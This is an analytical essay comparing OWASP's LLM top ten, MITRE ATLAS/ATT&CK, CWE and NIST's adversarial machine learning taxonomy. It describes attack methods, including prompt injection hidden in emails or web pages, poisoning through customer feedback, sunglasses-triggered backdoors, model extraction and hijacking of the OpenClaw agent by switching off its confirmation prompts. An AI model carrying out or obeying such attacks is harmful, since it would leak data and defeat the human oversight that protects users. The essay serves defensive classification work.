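OWASP attributes the shortage of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work so hard to block these attacks that few clean successes reach a public database. This explanation is reasonable. If the bank with the fraud classifier refused all payments from accounts less than a month old, it would record almost no fraud through new accounts, however many criminals were still trying, so it would be a mistake to remove the rule because of those records.

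A count can also be low because few attackers tried, or because OWASP's classifiers filed successful attacks under other headings. Different measurements would distinguish between these explanations.

| Measurement | If teams defend well | If attacks are rare | If incidents are misfiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that defences block | Many | Few | No clear prediction |
| Successes where defences are weak | Many | Few | Many, mostly under other headings |
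| Count after sorting the same records by both entry point and impact | Still low | Still low | Much higher |

Counting blocked attempts is the most direct test, and companies that run filters for many customers could supply the numbers. They would have to count carefully, since filters also block harmless messages that look like attacks.

A second way to test OWASP's case is to look at attacks that face weak defences, and these pose a difficulty for it. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as an increasingly viable and mostly undefended route for prompt injection. If defences explain the low count, successful attacks should be accumulating on that route. If they aren't, defences would not be the reason. Either attackers have little interest in the route yet or their successes go unrecorded.

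Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Defences that are falling behind attackers seem unlikely to keep a very common attack out of the top ten, though they might if the surrounding software prevents harm after the model has been fooled, as OWASP recommends. DCOD, however, credits filters that companies install in front of the model.

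The defense effect also fits harm databases better than vulnerability databases. Harm databases record events, so fewer successful attacks should mean fewer entries. But researchers can report a product flaw to a vulnerability database even if no criminal has ever used it. When a type of attack becomes famous, more researchers look for it, which could well increase the number of reports.

Misfiling is at least as good an explanation, given the layers in OWASP's diagram. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email, and an assistant that reads the inbox obeys it and sends out customer files. The company's notice will probably describe a data leak and may never mention the email. A classifier that gives each record one heading would count the event as sensitive information disclosure. The bank's lost weekend raised the same problem, because its cause fitted one entry and its loss another.

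The little that is known about the incident ranks fits this explanation. Prompt injection, an entry point, did badly, while disclosure and misinformation, both impacts, did well. Three entries are too few to settle the matter, but supply chain attacks and poisoning could help, because they are also entry points and OWASP claims no special defensive effort against them. If they also did much worse by incidents than in the vote, misfiling would be the better explanation. Misfiling would be a weaker explanation if the classifiers could assign several headings to a record.

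OWASP's diagram allows for some of this overlap. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a blog post about the report, explains that OWASP draws all four amplifiers with dashed outlines because each can belong to more than one layer. Excessive agency, for example, can also be an entry point when an attacker has already compromised a tool that the model uses. Sorting each record separately by entry point, amplifier and impact would make the count consistent with the diagram.

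The project also resolved its two big disagreements differently. The leads concluded that the incident data understated the risk of prompt injection, but that voters had understated the risk of misinformation. Both conclusions may be right. But without a test stated in advance, a project could use the defense effect to justify keeping any popular risk that has few incidents.

### Misinformation and failures without an attacker

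OWASP is now concerned that misinformation can cause wrong actions, as well as mislead people who trust a chatbot too much. Its leads point out that model outputs now generate code, authorise actions and trigger other tools. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that files a critical ticket for a flaw that doesn't exist, which wastes three hours of an engineer's time. If the assistant had write access to live systems, the same mistake could do much more damage.

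Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, thinks the vote and the incident data differ because the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and the data reflect what has caused harm. Invicti's claim that misinformation shows the widest difference on the list is doubtful, because prompt injection fell at least ten places between the vote and the incident count, and misinformation could match that only if voters had ranked it eleventh or lower.

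Misinformation usually involves no attacker. Infosecurity Magazine lists hallucinations (information the model makes up), ambiguous prompts and biased data among its causes. The maintainers of a vulnerability database have little reason to record a wrong answer from a product that is working as designed, but a database of AI harms can include it whether or not anyone meant harm. If the project had used only vulnerability databases, misinformation might well have stayed near the bottom of the list. The choice of databases therefore partly determines whether failures without an attacker count as security risks.

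The harm database could also overstate how often such failures happen. Users can see a wrong answer and complain about it, whereas a competent thief tries to avoid detection. If the database relies heavily on news reports, it will over-represent embarrassing chatbot errors. Incident counts can therefore be too high for misinformation and too low for theft, largely because visible harms are more likely to be reported.

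Excessive agency doesn't require an attacker either. OWASP's definition covers damaging actions that follow unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs, and only manipulation implies that someone intended harm. The entry rose from sixth to third, which Help Net Security attributes to both the vote and the data. This is the best evidence in the 2026 list that a category about autonomy can rank high even if not every case involves an attack, although OWASP refers readers to a separate list once a model acts with tools and memory.

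The agreement between voters and data is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears. Practitioners read about incidents, so a few spectacular failures by agents could raise both the vote and the incident count. Larry Maccherone, a software founder quoted by ReversingLabs, objects to the high ranking for another reason: he argues that a system needs agency to find and repair its own faults, and that restricting it would leave organisations with something less capable and less secure. His argument is about how much to restrict systems, not how often systems with too much freedom cause damage.

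### What the incident records leave out

The dataset counts as incidents both real events, such as the bank's lost weekend, and flaws listed in vulnerability databases. Each flaw is one entry, whether it harmed nobody or thousands of people before anyone patched it. The combined total therefore measures neither the number of attacks nor the amount of damage.

The project also set aside 1,075 records, about 14% of the collection, because they lacked enough detail. Some types of risk probably have a larger share of vague records than others, so excluding these records could distort the ranking. For example, a company that has just lost customer data may know what leaked long before it knows how, and it may have legal reasons to reveal little. With at least eleven categories and one heading per record, the average category would hold at most about 604 of the sorted records, so the discarded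 records could move a category a long way up the ranking.

Classifier errors could also affect the results. Even at 95% accuracy, the classifiers would have mislabeled about 330 of the 6,639 records. Random errors would mostly distort the smaller categories, while systematic ones, such as repeatedly labeling prompt injections as leaks, could change the order near the top. ReversingLabs describes the classifiers but gives no error rate. The usual check is to have several people label a sample of records independently, measure how often they agree, and compare the classifiers' labels with theirs in each category. Overall accuracy would not reveal the most important error here, because a classifier could do well on average and still miss most prompt injections.

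Incident counts also lack the denominator that OWASP had for web applications in 2021. A hundred incidents would be far more alarming among a thousand agents than among ten million chatbots. Excessive agency may have risen partly because companies now run many more agents. A high count is therefore poor evidence that any single system is dangerous, but it can still justify a high ranking, since readers of a top ten want to know where damage is occurring.

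### What a list for predictive models would need

The same method would be harder to apply to fraud detectors or credit models, because their failures seldom appear in vulnerability databases. A public identifier for a flaw is useful when many organisations run the same product, but only the bank runs its classifier. After the fraud ring's weekend of thefts, the bank would probably record 300 losses, tighten its retraining and tell no one. It might never find out that the ring had poisoned the model, because every false label came from a genuine account holder.

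The mass freeze would be easier to notice, because some of the tenants who lost access to their accounts would have called a newspaper. A harm database might then record that a bank's software had wrongly frozen 4,000 accounts. It would be less likely to record that a reviewer had confirmed the freezes in bulk, because journalists can rarely see what happened inside the review team. A classifier reading that record would find a false alarm and no failure of oversight. Incident counts will therefore tend to understate oversight failures, even when they capture the resulting harm.

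Test results could fill much of this gap. OWASP could ask auditors, penetration testers and banks' own model validators how many fraud models they had examined and how many had a given weakness, such as accepting labels from day-old accounts for retraining. Banks would want anonymity. Because their models differ more than web applications do, contributors would also need an agreed test for each weakness. OWASP could then compare the share of tested systems that had each weakness.

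Oversight can be tested in the same way. A bank could put 50 wrongful freezes into the reviewer's queue, some on a quiet day and some during a rush, and count how many the reviewer confirmed. The accounts could be simulated so that no real customers were locked out. If several banks did this, OWASP would know how often human review fails when reviewers are busy, without waiting for a reported disaster.

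To find real events, the project would need sources that record them even when there was no attacker or defective product, such as companies' internal reviews, complaints to regulators and court records. Each record should have separate fields for the cause, the control that failed and the harm. For the mass freeze, the cause would be an unfamiliar payment pattern, the failed control would be a review, and the harm would be a loss of access. For the fraud ring, the cause would be poisoning through customer feedback and the harm would be a financial loss. Voters would have to include people who run such models, because chatbot experts may know little about how a lender collects feedback on its loans.

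Even then, some risks would leave too little data to rank. The web application list reserves places for risks chosen by survey, so readers can tell which categories rest mainly on judgement. A single weighted score lowers the rank of every risk that the data miss, and the leads then have to explain each exception. For predictive models, where data will be scarce for years, reserved places would probably work better, provided that OWASP set their number before anyone saw the counts.

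## What MITRE's ATLAS and CWE catalogues admit

MITRE's catalogues have no fixed length, so it doesn't have to pick ten risks or rank them, but it still needs rules for what to include. An entry in ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has to describe something an attacker does. An entry in CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), a catalogue of flaws in software and hardware, has to describe a mistake in how someone designed or built a product. The same flaw can therefore lead to an entry in both catalogues, while a failure that happens without an attack can appear only in CWE, if at all.

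### How MITRE built ATLAS

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of what intruders do in computer networks. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018; revised 2020) explains the design. The tactics (an attacker's short-term goals, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords) form the columns of a matrix. Each column lists that tactic's techniques, some of which are divided into more specific sub-techniques.

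ATLAS also contains case studies, which break an attack into steps and identify the technique used in each. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training firm CyberDefenders, describes a 2020 case in which Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud computing resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

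ATLAS classifies querying the model under AI Model Access, and preparing an attack using a copy of it under AI Attack Staging. MITRE created these two tactics for ATLAS and took the other 14 from ATT&CK. The overlap makes sense because an attack on a model can begin like any other intrusion, for example with the theft of an engineer's password.

ATLAS first appeared in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. According to *MITRE ATLAS Assess*, a summary by the consultancy Rubinlake, MITRE developed it with 12 industry and academic groups and began with behaviours that Microsoft and MITRE had vetted as effective against machine learning systems in production. Many of the early case studies did not involve language models. The two that MITRE added in *October 2021* (2021) concern backdoors in the models inside mobile apps and attacks on neural networks that detect malware.

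### ATT&CK's tests for a new technique

Strom and colleagues describe the choice of entries as "as much of an art as it is a science". They consider whether adversaries use a technique, whether there are technical references for it, and whether it differs enough from existing techniques. They weigh these factors together, so one weak factor doesn't automatically rule out a candidate.

For adversary use, they distinguish four situations:

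- public sources report that attackers use the technique;
- only private sources report its use, but the technique itself is publicly known;
- attackers probably use it, but reports are scarce, perhaps because the sources are sensitive;
- no source reports any use.

MITRE can admit a technique even in the last situation if it seems useful to attackers and likely to be adopted. There is some justification for this, because most incidents never become public, and MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that attackers often adopt newly published techniques quickly. Still, an entry in ATT&CK doesn't prove that anyone has carried out the attack.

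Technical references count for less in the decision. They point readers to background, tools, harmless uses of the same behaviour, and advice on detection.

The test for distinctness is the most detailed. Strom and colleagues compare the candidate with existing techniques on its objective, the actions involved, who uses it, what it requires, and how defenders detect and prevent it. They also ask whether defenders would naturally treat the two as one problem. If a behaviour is carried out and defended against in much the same way as an existing technique, it should become part of that technique's entry.

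Process injection, which hides malicious code inside a legitimate program that is already running, has its own entry in ATT&CK because many groups of attackers use it and its core behaviour differs from related methods. SQL injection, which inserts database commands into a web application, is very common but has no entry of its own. Strom and colleagues treat it as one way to exploit internet-facing software, since its variants call for similar detection and the same secure programming practices. OWASP's web application list does have a category for injection. That list is for developers, who can prevent the flaw, while ATT&CK is mostly for people who have to detect intruders.

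These comparisons help classify the case of the fraud ring that confirmed its own payments as genuine, which OWASP could file under either data poisoning or model skewing. The ring's objective is the same as in other poisoning attacks, but the attack has different requirements and the bank's defences against it are different. This makes it a good case for adding a sub-technique, "poisoning through customer feedback", under ATLAS's existing Poison Training Data technique. OWASP's flat list has no second level.

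A hierarchy still leaves some overlap. Strom and colleagues allow several techniques to apply to the same behaviour, and tell analysts to record each one the evidence supports.

### Three levels of evidence

In September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) added a maturity field to each ATLAS technique, which gives the level of evidence behind the technique's use. The table applies the three maturity definitions to ATLAS case studies on models other than language models.

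| Level | Evidence required | Case study |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique works in a research or academic setting | Researchers altered the web addresses that a botnet generates until a neural network no longer recognised them |
| Demonstrated | The technique works in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system | Microsoft's red team made the cloud-resource model approve requests it should have refused |
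| Realized | A threat actor has used the technique in a real incident | Somebody uploaded altered copies of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service through which security firms share suspicious files |

The third placement is the least certain. The files could have corrupted the training data of malware detectors, but the uploader's purpose is unknown. The campaign against Gmail's spam filter, which Vassilev and colleagues report, is a clearer case of real attackers trying to poison a classifier.

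The levels fix a problem with ATT&CK's discretion by showing readers whether an entry rests on a laboratory result or a crime. They would have been useful in OWASP's machine learning list, which doesn't distinguish attacks that criminals have carried out from those that only researchers have. They also let MITRE include attacks on systems with few public incidents. Strom and colleagues foresaw this lack of evidence. They thought a catalogue could still follow ATT&CK's method where little is known about real attackers, but it would have to include many theoretical or red-team behaviours and would no longer be an ATT&CK model.

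Maturity doesn't measure how often a technique is used, though. One incident is enough for Realized, and further incidents don't raise the level. The level also applies to the technique as a whole, not to a particular kind of system. If criminals have evaded a malware detector, evasion is Realized, but a bank learns little from this about how often thieves evade fraud classifiers. A malware author can usually test a file against a detector many times without penalty, whereas each test payment puts an account at risk.

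The levels also depend on victims' reports. If banks don't report their losses, a technique that works well against private models may stay at Feasible for years after the first theft.

### How quickly the agent entries grew

MITRE's release notes and data files show how much of the growth in ATLAS is recent.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
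| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | about 70 | 57 |

The first row comes from MITRE's *June 2021* (2021). In the last row, the counts of tactics and techniques come from MITRE (2026), while the count of case studies and the approximate combined total of techniques and sub-techniques come from CyberDefenders. MITRE added a net 36 techniques in the first four years and three months, and another 35 in the next eight months.

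Agents account for much of the recent growth. The September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all about agents or language models. They include planting false content in an agent's memory, changing its configuration and using its tools to send data out. MITRE developed new agent techniques for that release with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity also contributed to the first update of 2026, which added techniques such as AI Agent Clickbait, in which a web page lures an agent into clicking a link or copying malicious code.

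MITRE now publishes a new version of ATLAS every month (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), while ATT&CK comes out twice a year. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations (MITRE's word for controls) and 20 case studies from a project that MITRE began with its partners in 2024.

These numbers are poor evidence that agents have become more dangerous than other systems. A catalogue grows where people study attacks and send in reports, and a company that sells protection for agents has good reason to study agents. Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds and other banks also took part in the project and presumably run fraud classifiers, but they have much less reason to publish how someone got past one.

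### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can carry out tasks across its user's computer and online accounts. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four ways to attack it:

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. Through them, he or she could read passwords for connected services and make the agent run commands.
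- Researchers published an add-on with a malicious prompt hidden inside it, and exploited flaws in the add-on registry to make it look trustworthy.
- A researcher built a link that, after one click, let an attacker change the agent's settings and take over the computer.
- Researchers at HiddenLayer, a security company, hid instructions in a web page that gave an attacker lasting control of the agent.

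MITRE reports seven new techniques from this work. They aren't easy to identify, because at least six of the 14 techniques in its results table were already in ATLAS by September 2025, including prompt injection and agent memory poisoning. Under ATT&CK's test for distinctness, something that works only on OpenClaw would normally be an example of a broader technique, not a separate technique.

Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, writes that the team identified the techniques adversaries rely on, but all four cases came from researchers. They show what works against OpenClaw, and criminals may well prefer other techniques. MITRE nevertheless rates supply chain compromise and data theft through an agent's tools as Realized, so the evidence that criminals use those techniques must have come from outside the four cases.

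The investigation also found that OpenClaw needs no approval for destructive operations, such as deleting files, using passwords or sending data out. MITRE lists this as a vulnerability beside the techniques of collecting, stealing and destroying data. The matching mitigation, "Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions", requires a person to approve what the agent does. So the report treats the lack of human oversight only as something that makes an attack easier.

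Attackers can also target oversight. In the one-click attack, the intruder could switch off the setting that makes OpenClaw ask its user for confirmation, which MITRE lists as a technique called Modify AI Agent Configuration. If a user switches off the same setting because the questions are annoying, and the agent then deletes a year of work by mistake, the user has lost the same protection and perhaps more data, but this doesn't count as a technique because there was no attacker.

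### What a mapping of real attackers found missing

One way to look for gaps in a catalogue is to try to place real cases in it. Anthropic, an AI company, did this with ATT&CK. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the company examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched what each account holder had done with AI to ATT&CK's techniques. Of these account holders, 560 (67.3%) had used AI to prepare an attack, for example by writing malware, and 54 (6.5%) had used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered.

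Anthropic concluded that ATT&CK doesn't fully capture what makes these attackers dangerous. The least skilled used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so counting techniques is a poor way to tell who poses the greater threat. ATT&CK also breaks an attack into separate actions, which makes it easy to miss when one AI system has carried out many stages in a row with little human effort.

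The sample includes only customers whom one company caught and whose accounts contained enough detail to classify. It excludes skilled attackers who avoided detection or ran their own models, and they may use AI differently.

MITRE has since added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to ATT&CK's matrix for company networks, in version 20, released on 13 October 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). A Japanese news report, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), lists prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents among the new techniques. The old division, in which ATT&CK covered networks and ATLAS covered models, is therefore less clear, and an attack on an agent in a company's network could now have an entry in both.

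Anthropic's method could find only attacks missing from the catalogue, because every case in its sample was an attack. To find missing accidents, a study would have to start from records of harm, intended or not, and count the cases that fit no technique, such as the bank's mass freeze.

### CWE's entries for mistakes

CWE lists weaknesses, not attacks or their consequences. The bank's practice of training on unchecked labels from outsiders could be an entry, but the poisoning and the customers' losses could not. This rule keeps the catalogue useful to developers, who can't remove the fraud ring but can change how the bank retrains its model.

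Strom and colleagues make the same distinction from the opposite direction. They say that SQL injection exploits poor code design, and refer readers to CWE for details. Process injection, by contrast, misuses a function that legitimate programs also need, so there may be no mistake for a developer to correct. The two catalogues therefore don't match entry for entry.

OpenClaw shows that the underlying mistakes can be ordinary. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a security publisher, sorts a set of OpenClaw vulnerabilities under three CWE entries, none of them specific to AI: CWE-522 (weakly protected passwords and keys), CWE-269 (mistakes in assigning privileges) and CWE-284 (poor control over who can access what). A builder who read only about new attacks on agents might overlook that the first repair is to protect the passwords, as in any other program.

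CWE also has a few entries specific to AI. CWE-1039 covers automated recognition systems, such as image or speech classifiers, that don't adequately detect or handle inputs altered to make them misclassify. Evasion attacks exploit this weakness. The entry is awkward because almost any classifier can be fooled with enough effort, and "adequately" doesn't specify how much resistance is enough. Unlike a password check, which is either missing or not, a classifier's resistance has to be judged against its use. A fraud classifier that resists 95% of altered payments might be adequate for a small shop but far too weak for a bank.

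The later entries concern generative AI. CWE-1426 covers products that don't properly validate a generative model's output, and CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside input without neutralising instructions hidden in it. CWE-1427 illustrates the rule because prompt injection is the attack, and the weakness is the failure to keep data and instructions apart. CWE-1434 covers settings that make a generative model produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs, which can happen without an attacker.

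CWE can therefore include some failures that involve no attacker, provided that they come from a mistake in the product. CWE-1039 wouldn't cover the mass freeze, because the tenants hadn't altered their payments to deceive anyone. But the bank's software froze 4,000 accounts with no limit or prior approval, and a missing limit is a design flaw that an engineer can fix, so it could be a CWE entry like a missing access check. The reviewer's bulk confirmation of the freezes fits CWE less well, because too few staff and too little time are flaws in how the bank runs the system rather than in the product.

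### Why ATLAS has no column for accidents

The mass freeze does not fit ATLAS, and adding another technique wouldn't help. Each technique belongs to at least one tactic, and a tactic is an adversary's goal. No adversary was involved when the landlord moved its rent account, so the freeze doesn't belong under any tactic.

Whether damage to a system or its data belongs under the Impact tactic depends on the intruder's intention. Strom and colleagues explain that deleting files to destroy them belongs under Impact, while deleting them to hide the traces of a break-in belongs under Defense Evasion. An agent that deletes files by accident has neither intention, so although Impact is the obvious candidate, this distinction doesn't settle where the act belongs.

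The evidence levels raise the same problem. Realized requires a threat actor, so the accidental freezing of 4,000 accounts could never qualify, even if it happened at every bank in the country. MITRE could record the freeze at most as Feasible or Demonstrated, and only after somebody had shown how to cause one on purpose. An extortionist could quite possibly cause one by sending thousands of small payments to an unfamiliar recipient, and then threaten to do it again. The catalogue would then list the freeze as an attack, although the bank's experience had already shown that it could happen.

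There is a good argument for leaving ATLAS as it is. Security teams use it to plan mock attacks and decide what to monitor, and a red team can't imitate an attacker if the entry doesn't have one. The mitigations often help with accidents anyway. Requiring human approval would stop an agent from deleting files whether the command came from an attacker or a misunderstanding.

Readers find the mitigations through the techniques, so a bank that expected no attack could miss the control, as it could in the AI Exchange. It might also choose a control that works only against attackers, such as a filter for malicious inputs, when a limit on automatic freezes would have worked with or without an attacker.

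A separate catalogue of accidents would avoid this without changing ATLAS. Strom and colleagues accept that others can apply ATT&CK's method outside its field, and cite a project that did so for misinformation campaigns, though those still had adversaries. A catalogue of accidents could keep two of ATT&CK's three core ideas, its reliance on real events and its middle level of detail, but would have to give up the adversary's perspective. Its columns could instead be the points where someone might have stopped the harm. For the mass freeze, these would be the classifier's score, the automatic freeze and the review.

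## How NIST derives attack categories from the attacker's goals

In NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev and colleagues categorize an attack by answering a fixed set of questions about it, whereas MITRE compares each new technique with those already in its catalogue. NIST's questions let readers see why a category exists and sometimes notice that one is missing. But most of the questions are about the attacker, so they can't be answered for risks that don't involve one.

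### The dividing principles

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by five questions:

- Is the system predictive or generative?
- Does the attack take place while the model is training or after deployment?
- Which property of the system does the attacker want to violate?
- What can the attacker control?
- What does the attacker know about the system?

For predictive AI, NIST groups attacks by three attacker goals. An attack on availability stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. An attack on integrity makes the model fail at its intended task and produce output that suits the attacker. An attack on privacy leaks restricted information about the training data or the model.

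The fourth question has six possible answers. In the first five, the attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives after deployment ("testing data"), or may only be able to send queries and read the results. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction: the attacker can add training examples but can't choose their labels. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (everything about the system) through gray-box to black-box (little or nothing).

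The taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. Breaking into the server that runs the model belongs in conventional security taxonomies. The type of data doesn't affect an attack's category, so an attack on an image classifier and one on a model that uses tables of loan records can share a category.

### The categories for predictive AI

The table shows the predictive branch, arranged by goal. Each number follows the prefix NISTAML in the taxonomy's index.

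| Goal | Category | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Data poisoning (.013) | Corrupts training data until the model performs badly on everything | Control of training data |
| Availability | Model poisoning (.011) | Changes the parameters to the same end | Control of the model |
| Availability | Energy-latency (.014) | Sends inputs that make the model slow and power-hungry | Query access |
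| Availability or integrity | Clean-label poisoning (.012) | Poisons training data without choosing the labels | Control of training data, except labels |
| Integrity | Evasion (.022) | Alters an input so that the model misclassifies it | Control of inputs |
| Integrity | Black-box evasion (.025) | Does the same by trial and error | Query access |
| Integrity | Targeted poisoning (.024) | Changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs | Control of training data |
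| Integrity | Backdoor poisoning (.023) | Teaches the model to misclassify any input that contains a trigger | Control of training data and inputs |
| Integrity | Clean-label backdoor (.021) | Does the same without choosing the labels | As above, except labels |
| Integrity | Model poisoning (.026) | Builds a targeted flaw or a backdoor into the parameters | Control of the model |
| Privacy | Reconstruction (.032) | Recovers the content of training data | Query access |
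| Privacy | Membership inference (.033) | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | Query access |
| Privacy | Property inference (.034) | Learns general facts about the training data | Query access |
| Privacy | Model extraction (.031) | Obtains the architecture or parameters | Query access |

The index also has a heading for supply chain attacks, with model poisoning (.051) as its only entry. This heading departs from the scheme because a supply chain is a route into the system, not a goal.

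An attacker with white-box knowledge can treat evasion as an optimisation problem, calculating how each pixel affects the model's error to find the smallest change that moves an input into another class. Without that knowledge, the attacker can estimate these effects from repeated queries. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is still a lot for a thief who queries the model by making payments. The attacker can also practise on a substitute model, as Microsoft's red team did. In some fields the altered input must also keep working. Malware, for example, must still run after it has been changed to evade a detector.

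The attacker's goal affects how easily a defender can detect poisoning. In 2008, researchers attacked a spam filter's availability by training it on spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email. The filter then blocked so much legitimate email that it was hardly usable. Defenders can usually detect an availability attack like this because the model's accuracy falls. Targeted poisoning is much harder to notice because the model still performs well on nearly everything outside the target.

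The fraud ring that confirmed its own payments as genuine aimed to compromise the integrity of the bank's classifier, making it accept one pattern of payment but otherwise work normally. Its attack was therefore targeted poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe a variant that fits this attack well, since it affects a group of similar inputs and requires little knowledge of the model. Under OWASP's definitions, the same attack belongs to two entries.

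The attacker's goal isn't always so clear. Vassilev and colleagues discuss detectors that monitor industrial plants for attacks. An attacker can imitate faulty sensor signals while the detector is being retrained, so that it later misses a real attack. They classify this as availability poisoning, but it looks more like an integrity violation, because the detector runs normally and misses what it should catch.

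Attackers often extract a model only as a step towards evasion, so classifying model extraction as a privacy attack describes what they obtain first, which may not be what they ultimately want. Property inference needs its own entry partly because differential privacy, which protects individual records, did not work against it in several studies.

### Deriving a category for a face recogniser

Suppose a security firm uses an image classifier to recognise employees at its door. An employee wants to let in an outsider. He submits training photos of himself in an unusual pair of sunglasses, and the outsider later arrives in the same pair. The category follows in five steps:

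1. The classifier matches a photo to a name, so the system is predictive.
2. The employee tampers with the training photos, so the attack begins in training.
3. The pair want the classifier to take the outsider for the employee, which violates integrity.
4. They control some training photos and what the camera sees later. The personnel office adds the labels, and the employee's name on each photo is correct, so they don't control the labels.
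5. They know nothing about the model, so the attack is black-box.

The result is a clean-label backdoor triggered by the sunglasses. The final step doesn't affect the category, because the index gives black-box attacks their own category only for evasion. The example is realistic, since researchers have poisoned face recognisers using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned samples than attacks with false labels, though.

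Changing one answer leads to another category. If the employee could also label photos, he could label pictures of other people wearing the sunglasses with his own name, which would be ordinary backdoor poisoning. If the pair left the training data alone and relied on specially printed glasses frames at the door, the attack would be evasion. The defences change too, since checking the labels might expose the false names but would not reveal a problem with the employee's own photos.

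### Combinations without an entry

Because the categories come from combinations of answers, a reader can look for combinations that have no entry. One is poisoning a predictive AI model's training data to compromise privacy. All the privacy entries for predictive AI concern leaks from a deployed model, yet Vassilev and colleagues cite two papers in which poisoning the training data made property inference more effective. Their index for generative AI lists backdoor poisoning under privacy.

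Another gap appears if an extortionist who controls only the inputs to a deployed model deliberately triggers a mass freeze at the bank to deny customers access to their money. The only availability entry for an attacker with that access is energy-latency, but his attack wouldn't slow the classifier. It could count as evasion, since the classifier gives wrong scores, but that category leaves out his goal of locking the accounts. Whether he attacks integrity or availability depends on whether "the system" means the model or the bank's whole payment process, and Vassilev and colleagues use the term in both senses.

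The taxonomy has a larger gap in its coverage of learned controllers, such as software that has learned to run a building's heating. Engineers often train these controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a reward. The taxonomy defines this method, but its predictive branch describes no attacks specific to it.

Somebody still has to test whether an empty combination is a risk, because the attack may be impossible or too much trouble for any attacker.

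### What the generative branch adds

Generative AI adds a fourth goal, misuse. The attacker tries to get around the owner's restrictions on the model, for example to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon. The bank's classifier only produces scores, so it has no forbidden output to extract.

Attackers may also have a new capability, control of resources, which means they can change a web page or document that the model will read. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, where someone other than the user plants the instructions. Goals separate the categories less well here than in the predictive branch, because prompt injection can serve all four goals, and its number, .018, appears under each of them.

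Vassilev and colleagues spend only about half a page on the security of agents. They treat an agent as a generative model with tools, which is open to the same attacks as other generative models but can do more damage, such as running an attacker's code or sending out data. They considered research on agent security to be still at an early stage in 2025. They discuss agent security only in the generative branch, so they don't separately address the bank's classifier, which can freeze accounts on its own.

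### Whether research volume is a good guide to risk

Vassilev and colleagues drew on an extensive literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. NIST describes the result as a taxonomy of "the most widely studied and effective attacks", but doesn't specify how widely studied or effective an attack must be to qualify. The literature is too large to cover completely. A search in July 2024 found more than 11,354 papers since 2021.

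The taxonomy's own examples suggest that researchers don't mostly study what criminals do, so the number of papers on an attack may be a poor guide to its risk. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition, many of them by people seeking unemployment benefits. The attempts involved masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get past the same service in a $2.5 million fraud. These methods have little in common with the optimisation techniques that take up most of the taxonomy's pages on evasion.

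Research on poisoning is similarly mismatched with real attacks. The three real cases Vassilev and colleagues give are the campaign against Gmail's spam filter, the altered ransomware on VirusTotal, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted within a day in 2016. None involved a backdoor, although the literature on defences against backdoors is far larger than the literature on other kinds of poisoning. All three attacks relied on a model that kept learning after its release. For a bank deciding how much to worry about poisoning, that fact would be more useful than a count of papers.

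Convenience explains part of the difference. Images suit researchers because small changes to pixels work well with standard optimisation methods, while changes to a program or a payment have to respect many more constraints. In the slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) attributes the growth in papers to the lack of any proof that AI algorithms are secure. Researchers can therefore keep publishing attacks on one another's defences, even if nobody outside a laboratory is ever attacked. One group defeated 13 defences in a single study.

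Attacks that only researchers have carried out still deserve attention, because papers can reveal a danger before criminals exploit it and some real attacks leave few traces. For example, a person may never find out that a thief identified their medical record through membership inference. Extensive research on an attack is reasonable evidence that it is feasible, but weak evidence that it is common. ATLAS's evidence levels at least separate laboratory results from real incidents, whereas NIST's index lists evasion and property inference together without such labels.

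### The numbered index

The 2025 edition was the first to include an index. Vassilev says the index lets people refer to attacks and mitigations precisely and helps companies build products that check compliance. Suppose the bank's contract requires a supplier to test its model against NISTAML.022. Software can match that identifier to one in the supplier's test report, even if the supplier calls the attack "input manipulation" instead of "evasion".

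This works only if the number always refers to the same attack. If a later edition gave .022 to a different attack, the supplier could run the wrong test and still appear to comply. A publisher can avoid this by never reusing a number and by issuing a new one when a definition changes substantially.

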